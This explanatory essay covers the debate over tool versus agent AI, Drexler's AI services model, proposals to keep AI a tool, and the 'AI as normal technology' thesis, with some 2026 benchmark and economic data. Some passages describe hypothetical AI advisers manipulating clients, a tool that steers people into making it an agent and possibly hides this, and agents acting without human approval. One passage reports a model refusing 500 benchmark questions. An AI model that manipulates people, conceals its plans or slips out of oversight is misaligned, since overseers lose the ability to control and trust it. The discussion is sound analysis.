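Size explains at most part of the pattern. The preview model with 397 billion parameters did better than the one with 35 billion, but Intern-S1 Pro, with about a trillion, came last of the 28 models. Intern-S2 scored higher than eight of the general models, including Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3. The developers of the leading general models have also spent far more on training, and Han and colleagues ran several of those models at their highest reasoning setting. They accept that their comparison cannot separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size, training and settings.

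Refusals distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 500 questions, and Han and colleagues counted each refusal as a mistake, so the model scored 30.6%. It answered 55.5% of the remaining questions correctly, although those may have been easier than the ones it refused.

In three of the four science models, about 40% of errors came mainly from relying on remembered knowledge over the evidence in the image, compared with a median of 21.5% for all 28 models. More training on scientific text could encourage this tendency, since it teaches a model what experiments usually find. But the tendency is not inevitable, since the largest preview model's share was 24.3%, nearly the same as that of the general models.

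To measure the effect of specialisation, researchers would have to test each science model against the general model it is based on, with the same settings. Han and colleagues do not make that comparison. Like the finance version of Ling 3.0 Flash, a science model could be much better than its base model and still lose to a stronger general one such as Gemini 4 Argon. These results give a laboratory choosing a model today good reason to prefer Gemini, but they do not show that scientific training was a waste.

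## Drexler's services and the dispute over tool AI

A laboratory that chooses Gemini over a science model still has to decide how much the model may do without human approval. People were already debating whether advanced AI should only advise them or also act for them before today's general models existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a research charity. The institute expected somebody to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it imagined as a machine far more capable than people in every relevant way, and expected the machine to reshape the world in pursuit of a goal. Its researchers therefore wanted to work out a safe goal in advance, but Karnofsky thought they had overlooked a safer design.

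### A map program as a model for advanced AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) uses Google Maps as its example of a tool. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and see another. Deceiving the driver would serve no purpose, because the program doesn't act to achieve an outcome. Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as short sets of instructions that differ only in the second step.

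| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Use the existing data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity | The same |
| Step 2 | Show a person the action, its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose either version of the second. IBM's Watson, for instance, played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by answering aloud, but it could instead list its best answers with a score for each. Since almost all software could run this way, Karnofsky thought people should expect the same of AGI. A tool could also help researchers design a safe agent by predicting what a proposed goal would lead to before they gave that goal to a machine that could act.

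Karnofsky answered three objections to tool AI. The first was that an AI that improves itself must be an agent. He replied that people could run the improvement for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. The second was that a tool might do something dangerous to collect data. He replied that it could list the data it needed and let people collect it, and that they could drop their checks on routine requests as these proved safe. The third was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He replied that people in such a hurry would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so security measures were needed to stop them.

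Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that the proposal sounds simple only in English. A real route planner searches only a small part of the possible routes, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the driver wants. A planner for problems that people can't solve would need to be much more inventive, perhaps doing original research and writing its own programs.

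Explaining a planner's answer is also hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence to produce a cure for cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the resulting protein will fold as predicted. Rewarding the planner for accurate predictions can also encourage self-fulfilling ones. In one example from the debate, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner replies that death is certain, which leads the patient to give up and die.

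Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software only makes suggestions. Cars apply stability control and computers reallocate memory without waiting for the user's approval. People notice the programs that require their approval and overlook the rest. This was a fair correction, and the systems that rank what Facebook's users see are now a very large example of software that acts without approval.

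*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a partial answer to the worry about manipulation. It distinguishes an adviser that developers optimise for results from one that they optimise for the results that would follow if the client took its advice.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the client follows it | 100 | 60 |
| Chance that the client agrees | 30% | 90% |
| Expected benefit | 30 | 54 |

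If developers score the adviser on expected benefit, it should recommend plan B, and it can raise its score further by making the client easier to persuade. If they score it only on the first row, it should recommend plan A and gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler accepts that competition may still favour advisers whose advice appeals for bad reasons.

An answer that is hard to explain is less of a problem when people can check it without understanding it. Lean can check a proof, and anyone can compare a weather forecast with the actual weather within days. A company's ten-year strategy has no such check, so people would need some other reason to trust a tool that plans one.

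### Whether agents will outcompete tools

Karnofsky's main claim was that tools are safer. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents anyway, for economic reasons and because agents learn better. The economic argument has four premises:

1. People want results, and advice is only a means to them. A driver wants to arrive, preferably without driving.
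2. As AI gets faster, the person who approves its actions causes a growing share of the delay.
3. As AI gets more accurate, that person catches fewer mistakes and may start to add more than they remove.
4. In markets and wars, those who stop requiring approval will beat those who don't.

The premise about delay rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for processes in which only one part gets faster. If approval takes a fraction *h* of the original time and the AI's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

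1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

This factor cannot exceed 1 ÷ *h*, however fast the AI becomes. Suppose a task takes an AI 50 minutes and a person needs another 10 minutes to approve the result.

| Speed of the AI | Total time | Speed-up of the whole task | Share of time spent on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 minutes | 1 | 17% |
| 10 times faster | 15 minutes | 4 | 67% |
| 100 times faster | 10.5 minutes | 5.7 | 95% |

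The arithmetic is right, but it applies to one task at a time. A company can have ten people approve ten tasks at once, which reduces the delay but adds wages. Speed is decisive in high-frequency trading, Branwen's example, but it matters much less for a legal memo that a partner will read tomorrow.

A company can also ask a person to approve only the finished work, although a system that works through all the steps alone is already an agent. Checking only at the end removes most of the delay, so companies seem to face more economic pressure to drop step-by-step approval than to drop the final check.

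How well the premise about mistakes holds depends on the field. Branwen points out that human error now causes most airline accidents and that it's unclear whether the pilots who oversee autopilots make flying safer. But those pilots handle situations that the autopilot cannot, and accident counts don't include the accidents they prevented.

Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is one example. But Waymo would never have become a taxi company with a system that only advised drivers.

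The argument about learning is less familiar, and Branwen considers it more important:

1. Every learning system depends on choices about which data to study, how long to compute and what design to use.
2. A system that makes these choices well learns more from the same resources.
3. The methods that teach an agent to act can also teach a system to make these choices.
4. A system that can run its own experiments can get information that is missing from any fixed collection of data.
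5. The best agents will therefore be more intelligent than the best tools, as well as faster.

A system that chooses its own tests may need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a chemical breaks down. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the answer to within about a degree. If it chooses the tests, it can start at 500 degrees, then try 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024.

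DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to about professional strength. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it into positions that the human games didn't contain.

Branwen also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, so the best agent can match the best tool when action is unhelpful and beat it when action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares the best possible systems without considering their cost, and Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

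A bigger weakness is that the argument relies on a very broad meaning of "action". In Branwen's sense, a network acts when it decides which part of a photograph to examine more closely. No doctor would want to approve that choice, and a hospital could still use the network only for advice. AlphaGo learned by acting, but a Go player could use it just to suggest moves. Most of the examples therefore support training models as agents, but don't establish whether anyone should let the trained models act in the world.

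GraphCast is a counterexample even for training, because it outperformed the physics-based forecast after learning from a fixed archive, without running any experiments. The evidence from language models is mixed. They got most of their breadth from text people had written, also without experiments. Training with rewards then added a lot. Harvey, for example, used it to nearly double Kimi K3's pass rate on its own legal benchmark.

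### "Turn me into an agent"

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion from much less:

1. Somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available.
2. One of those resources is the AI itself, which is unusually good at what it does.
3. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal."

A less explicit plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool so often and follow its advice so faithfully that the tool in effect acts through them.

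The argument works only for a tool that can consider plans involving itself. Google Maps can't, and one of Armstrong's readers remarked that it doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for Tunbridge Wells. A general model can consider such plans because it was trained on text about AI agents and can write the software that would turn it into an agent.

The claim that the AI is most useful as an agent is harder to accept as true for every goal. It assumes that the AI does better acting alone than advising a person, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. It also depends on what "best" includes, since the plan to use the AI as an agent may rank low if the person asking counts loss of control against it.

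Even when the conclusion follows, it can be harmless. If a manager asks a chatbot how to process 500 invoices a week, it may well recommend using an agent, and the manager can refuse. The frightening version of the argument also requires the tool to hide this part of its plan. Armstrong says only that it might, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. When readers asked him exactly when a tool becomes an agent, he answered that the concepts are clear at the extremes but unclear in between.

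### A growing collection of services

Karnofsky, Branwen and Armstrong mostly discuss one very capable system and whether it should act. In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, general capability belongs to a growing collection of systems. Shah's (2019) summary of Drexler's report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, but it would use that knowledge only to translate a text and would then stop.

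Drexler's argument runs as follows:

1. AI research consists of tasks, such as proposing a design, training it and testing it.
2. AI will gradually automate human tasks, including these.
3. AI development will therefore accelerate, even if no single system rewrites itself.
4. Automated development is itself a service, which receives a request for a new ability and delivers a system that has it.
5. A collection that can add any service it lacks is generally intelligent as a whole, even if each member is narrow.

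In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) explains that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. He calls the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so it is a forecast and, to some extent, a recommendation.

To match each request with a suitable service in the collection, Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as long lists of numbers, trained so that similar tasks have similar lists. If a clinic asks for a summary of a Portuguese medical record, software finds the service whose list is closest. If none is close enough, the request goes to a development service, which builds a new one. The first request is slow and expensive, but later requests of the same kind are not. Alibaba already used this kind of matching to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

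He expected the services to be specialised because bodies of knowledge overlap little. A company gains almost nothing by merging its daily work in organic chemistry, finance and customer relations. A single system that did all three would have to recreate the divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them. With separate services, developers can test each part and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals.

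Such a collection of services can supply agents, such as a self-driving car, to customers who need them. Drexler saw no compelling practical reason to build a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. But he thought somebody probably would build one unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He also accepted that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

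He also answers the argument from speed. On a battlefield or in a market, the need for quick reactions can justify handing over tactical decisions. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, so leaders can compare several excellent plans and choose one themselves. This is plausible for generals and chief executives, who will want to keep their authority. But most office work involves neither split-second decisions nor high-level strategy, so the distinction gives little guidance about who will control it.

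### One learner or many

Shah's main objection is that a single system trained on a whole task usually beats a structure designed by people. Engineers could build a speech translator from three parts that transcribe, translate and speak, but the transcript would lose the speaker's tone and the later parts couldn't recover it. One network trained from sound to sound can learn to keep whatever matters. Shah observed that this approach had already outperformed designed structures in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He expected services to come first because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

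Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agrees that services will probably replace people in most difficult mental work well before any single superhuman system exists. He has doubts about what happens next, because he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

Some tasks are also hard to divide among separate services. While writing his criticism, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service for understanding an idea and another for writing an essay would share that impression. If people must specify what each part does and how the parts communicate, he expects the resulting system to lose to one that learns its own internal organisation.

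Ngo also objects that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If services also need similar abilities, training each one separately is wasteful. Suppose training a system from scratch costs $50 million per job, while a general model costs $1 billion and adapting it costs $1 million per job. The general model is cheaper from the 21st job onwards, and for 100 jobs it costs $1.1 billion instead of $5 billion. These figures are invented and leave out running costs, which can still favour small specialised models.

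Another dispute is over how long the services would remain separate. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why nobody would combine some of them into an agent. A service that works for an hour and then stops could still write a plan with dangerous steps, and other software could carry it out. Shah conceded that the plan itself could be dangerous. He thought the danger would be easier to deal with there, partly because plans are easier to inspect, but admitted that he couldn't fully explain why.

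Ngo expected companies to create such combinations for ordinary commercial reasons. Once a chief executive can improve neither an AI's strategic advice nor another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then give the combined system an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

### The forecast after language models

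OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general language model, about a month after Drexler's report. Drexler reviewed the report section by section in 2023, when GPT-4 was available. He thought the general picture still fitted well but the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, but one model could now translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions.

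Drexler conceded that this seriously weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services, though he did not consider it decisive. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. He saw support for his view in how readily companies adapted general models to narrow jobs. Language models had also acquired their knowledge without acting in the world, so learning and acting were as separable as he had claimed.

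Three more years of evidence make it possible to score the main parts of the forecast.

| Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability will come from many narrow systems | General models receive about 83% of spending on generative models, though weather services still use their own networks | Mostly wrong |
| Systems will pass work to other systems that suit it better | Harvey routes requests among several models and has tested a cheap worker with an expensive adviser; mathematicians pair general models with Lean | Right, but many of the parts are general |
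| AI will work on bounded tasks | Users usually give an agent one job with a definite end, though some jobs are now very long | Mostly right |
| AI will help to build new AI services | Gemini wrote AlphaProof's practice problems, and models grade other models during training, but people still decide what to build | Partly right |
| AI will speed up its own development without one self-modifying system | METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI | Right so far |
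| There will be little demand for general systems that carry out large tasks alone | Anthropic sells the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem | Wrong |

The last forecast is in Ngo's wording, and a defender of Drexler could dispute its score. Claude Code doesn't rewrite its own weights while it works, and it stops when the job is done, so it resembles the task-focused agents that Drexler expected companies to sell. But if every such agent counts as a service, hardly any product could refute the forecast. Ngo complained in 2019 that "service" was as fuzzy a term as "AGI".

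Drexler forecast a collection of AI services something like a large firm, with a specialist for each kind of work. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes were also a collection, but apparently of many copies of the same general model.

The reasons for dividing work among systems have also changed. Drexler expected this division because no system would be good at everything. Companies now often divide work to save money, as with the worker and adviser. They could stop if the best models became cheap enough, whereas a division based on competence would last until one model mastered every field. So far, Shah has been more accurate about where ability comes from, and Drexler about how companies organize it in their products.

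### Proposals to keep AI a tool

Karnofsky thought in 2012 that AI would probably develop as a tool by default. The spread of agents has made this much less likely, and some researchers now want governments or developers to deliberately choose tools.

In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed that governments prevent the development of systems that combine high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy. Developers could still build systems with only one or two of these properties, such as AlphaFold or a driverless taxi. Under his proposal, governments would enforce the rule by limiting the computing power used to train and run models, and by imposing strict legal liability on developers who combine all three properties.

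Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed a different kind of system with colleagues the same year. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would suggest explanations for the available data and estimate how likely each is, and another would use all of them to answer questions. If it gave a 70% probability to an explanation in which a drug harms 10% of patients, and 30% to one in which the drug harms 60%, it would put a patient's risk at 25% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%) and leave the decision to a doctor.

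The usual objection to both proposals is competition. Branwen expects some people to choose agents whatever others do, and Ngo doubts that countries can coordinate well enough to prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic that people will keep control, partly because they expect adoption to be slow.

This objection applies less to Bengio's proposal because a company could keep its agents and also use a Scientist AI to supervise them. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate were too high. However, a check that wrongly blocked 1% of safe actions would interrupt about 39% of jobs that needed 50 actions, by the same arithmetic as in Harvey's all-pass test.

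A rule that allows tools but bans agents would also be hard to enforce. Karnofsky's case depended on how easily programmers could replace an instruction to act with an instruction to display the result. A customer can just as easily do the opposite by connecting an advisory model to software that carries out its advice. Aguirre's limits on computing power avoid some of this difficulty, since regulators can count large chips more easily than they can check whether somebody approved each step. But developers keep getting more ability from the same computation, so governments would have to lower the limits repeatedly, each time with the agreement of countries that hope to gain from agents.

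## AI as normal technology

Aguirre and Bengio would keep AI a tool through new laws or new designs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI by more ordinary means. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply small effects. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

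### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor intend their title, "AI as Normal Technology", as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool, and argue that treating it as a humanlike intelligence doesn't help anyone understand its effects on society. They predict that economic and social transformation will take decades, and that people and organisations will stay in control of AI far more advanced than today's. They call this their median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They recommend that governments invest in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, and avoid drastic restrictions designed for a superintelligence that may never exist.

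"AI as Normal Technology" uses the word "tool" more broadly than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky's tool displays a plan and waits, but the paper also counts systems that act, as long as people remain in control of them. A programming agent that completes 50 steps by itself can therefore be a tool under the paper's definition.

"AI as Normal Technology" classes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and makes many other inventions possible. Electricity is the same in every building, but people use it through thousands of different appliances. AI could develop the same way, with a few general models inside many specialised products. The paper does not forecast that narrow models will drive deployment. Its thesis mainly concerns how quickly AI changes people's work, and it could be right whether people use narrow or general models.

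### Four stages, each with its own limit

The original essay separates inventing AI methods from developing products and adopting them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the process into four stages. The examples below come from slides Narayanan prepared for a World Bank event.

| Stage | Example | Main limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Progress needs new research ideas and, for some skills, slow experience in the real world |
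| Products | A code editor with AI | An ability that usually works is not yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People take time to learn a tool and change their habits |
| Adaptation | "Extreme personalization" | Organisations, rules and laws have to change, often together |

Legal work illustrates all four. A general model learns to draft contracts, and a company such as Harvey builds a product around it. Lawyers then learn which drafts they can trust. Finally, a firm that bills by the hour has to change its prices, because otherwise it loses income whenever AI shortens a job. A better model would speed up the drafting, but the firm would still have to change its prices.

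Changes that need many organisations to cooperate are the hardest to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints still slow the rest.

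A simple calculation shows how much adoption matters. If AI assists a share *a* of all work and saves a fraction *s* of the time on it, output per hour rises by

1 ÷ (1 − *a* × *s*) − 1

This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. Narayanan's slides give an estimate of AI use in 0.5–3.5% of work hours. A later figure, for the end of 2025, is 5.7% of work tasks. The time savings in the table are invented, and the last column shows what would happen if AI did the assisted work instantly.

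| Share of work assisted | 25% of time saved | 50% of time saved | All time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 5.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| 12% | 3.1% | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Even a perfect AI would raise output per hour by only 6% if people used it for 5.7% of their work. This estimate leaves out work that nobody would have done without AI, such as most of OpenAI's 372 mathematical results, so it may understate the total benefit. Still, AI can improve greatly while the economy hardly changes if people use it for only a small share of their work.

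### Electricity in factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. Managers had to place machines where the belts could reach them. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, so they gained little.

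The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of production, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This required new buildings, and workers with different skills and more responsibility. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the great rise in American manufacturing productivity did not come until the 1920s.

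Steam was also slow to raise productivity. A December 2025 article in the IMF's magazine cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830. Until then, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to raise its overall productivity much.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its engine but kept the belts. However, a company can subscribe to a general model in minutes, without constructing a new building, so there is less reason to expect a 40-year delay. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start. Waymo, for example, built a driverless taxi service without having to persuade an existing taxi firm to reorganise. Even so, Google began that project in 2009, and the taxis still serve only a few cities.

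### Supervising AI as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI, which includes specifying what it should do, checking what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Machines changed manual work in a similar way. A crane operator lifts nothing by hand but still decides what to lift, where to put it and when to stop.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies will want human control over AI for commercial reasons. Many careless uses of AI have failed badly, so a company that cares about its reputation moves slowly with important tasks. Branwen's argument suggests the opposite, because every human approval takes time and a competitor may skip it. Which pressure is stronger will depend on how often the AI makes mistakes and who bears the cost. For example, an airline bears much of the cost of a crash, but a company that sends millions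 of misleading messages may bear very little.

Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for science. They write in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that scientists adopt AI much faster than journals and universities can check the quality of the results. The number of papers using AI quadrupled across 20 fields between 2012 and 2022, mostly before large language models were in use. Slow adoption therefore depends on somebody having both a reason and the power to reject bad work.

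### Do general models still need adapting?

Earlier general-purpose technologies needed separate engineering for each use, but a general AI model can translate a letter and correct a spreadsheet on the day a company releases it. This might remove most of the delay between developing a new ability and using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Hundreds of millions of people can have access to an ability that few of them use. OpenAI's "thinking" models, for example, had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide, yet fewer than one user in a hundred chose them on a typical day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion "slightly faster".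 They think it feels dramatically faster because people must now decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear of it.

The distinction is useful, but some of the evidence for it is outdated. ChatGPT users had to select a thinking model from a menu, so OpenAI could increase the number of people using one by changing the default. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that ChatGPT grew quickly to 100 million users and then took about a year to reach 200 million, which they interpret as a sharp slowdown. By October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

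Counting users may also be the wrong way to compare technologies from different periods. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog suggests measuring how quickly a technology spreads as a share of the population, because otherwise almost any popular modern product will seem to spread faster than the wheel.

### Could agents do the work of adoption?

If an agent can write software, it can presumably also connect a model to a company's database, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. The slow stages of deployment would then speed up as AI improves. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) goes further and argues that the whole disagreement depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. Developers already fill gaps in a model's abilities by paying people to record themselves doing a task and adding the recordings to the next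 model's training data.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits lie outside the AI, so a better design can't remove them. An agent could prepare a hospital's application for a new medical device in an hour, but the regulator may still want a year of patient results. Narayanan and Kapoor also think agents are less dependable than their test scores suggest. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. If an agent processes 95% of invoices correctly but nobody can tell which 5% are wrong, a person may still need to check them all.

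Companies' behaviour in 2025 supported Kapoor and Narayanan's view. OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, which it would have had little reason to pay for if agents could already do the job. But agents have improved since. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the report because Google had not released the code or the thousands of lines of instructions, but they accepted that it added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

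This objection seems more serious for software companies than for hospitals or courts. Agents can do a growing part of the remaining work of adoption where that work is mostly programming, but they can't grant themselves legal permission or settle a dispute between two departments over who is responsible for a mistake.

### How much change "normal" allows

Many critics accept the forecast of slow economic change but reject the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that AI can differ from past technologies even if its effects are gradual.

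*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* questions whether anyone would ordinarily call a world normal if AI automated a wide range of tasks and growing parts of many occupations, as Narayanan expects. The journalist Derek Thompson objects that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He agrees that the effects on jobs have been slow but worries much more about misuse.

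Narayanan and Kapoor have partly conceded the objection to the word "normal." In September 2025, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who consider AI exceptional. They reduced their thesis to the claim that a long chain of causes separates an AI's abilities from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They called this "a very weak claim" and acknowledged that many readers find it almost tautological.

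The claim that AI transforms society through a long chain of causes is hard to dispute, but it predicts very little, because a society could pass through the whole chain in five years. The AI Futures Project's forecasts conflict only with the further claim that transformation will take decades, and evidence for the chain doesn't establish that timeline.

The authors make a separate argument about misuse. In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, they wrote that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow diffusion in business therefore offers no protection against attackers, and safety depends on whether AI helps defence more than attack.

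### What changed in 2026

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. They thought the field was nowhere near that point, and that self-improvement could not remove limits outside the AI. Narayanan was more cautious at a leading machine learning conference in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

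He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the new condition matters because the AI Futures Project forecasts rapid self-improvement. If METR is right that AI already accounts for a large part of Anthropic's faster progress, the exception could become relevant within a few years. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how much of the economy still has to wait for human institutions after AI research has accelerated.

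Narayanan also described a future of human and AI "co-superintelligence", with jobs radically different from today's. A month earlier, he and Kapoor had tested their ideas on software engineering, the profession where AI is furthest advanced. In an essay reposted under *Software Engineering, Data Science, Measuring Factual Quality in the Age of AI* (2026), they argued that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't.

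### Profits and productivity

Business results so far fit the prediction. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 37% of the companies it surveyed had seen any effect of AI on operating profit, however small, and that this share was flat.

But profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower prices, so customers get the benefit. In other cases nobody gains much. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happens in law, where both sides in a dispute can use AI to produce more documents, and each then has more to read.

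Studies of the whole US economy avoid part of this problem because they include gains that go to customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI little or not at all. Effects on jobs and productivity were small and mixed. The recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI. The analysis dates mostly from June 2026.

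*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the boom in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures cover spending on AI and spending by people whose shares have risen, so they would be much the same if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman sees signs that using AI has raised productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

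### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

AI itself has progressed much faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table arranges some of Todd's results by where they fall in Narayanan and Kapoor's chain.

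| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Ability: LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Adoption: work tasks that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Sales: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
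| Economy: GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

AI capabilities have exceeded forecasts by the most, adoption has exceeded them by less, and the wider economy has done roughly what people expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework predicts this pattern. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

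Revenue fits the view of AI as normal technology less well. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Customers have evidently found AI worth paying for, although even $100 billion is only about 0.1% of world output. Some of the spending may be on experiments that companies will later abandon.

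The lack of a large economic effect is weak evidence against rapid transformation, because most people who predict such a transformation didn't expect a large effect yet. Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". The AI Futures Project forecasts that the major changes will follow the automation of AI research, which it expects in 2027. Both sides have therefore predicted the present about equally well.

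### Observations that would count against each side

The next few years should separate them better.

| What to watch | Against Narayanan and Kapoor | Against rapid transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Growth far above past rates within a few years, across many industries | Ordinary growth several years after AI automates most AI research |
| Profits | A steep rise in companies reporting an effect, including those that reorganised little | A share still near 37% after several more generations of models |
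| Setting up agents | General agents that work in most offices without special engineering | Engineers still needed for each new customer |
| Control | Companies that stop supervising important decisions do better than the rest | Companies that stop supervising lose money or customers |

According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has said that a general assistant that worked without special set-up in 2025 or 2026 would change his mind. The evidence is mixed. Claude Code can do long programming jobs from a single instruction, but most companies that replaced the model in a working application needed weeks of engineering.

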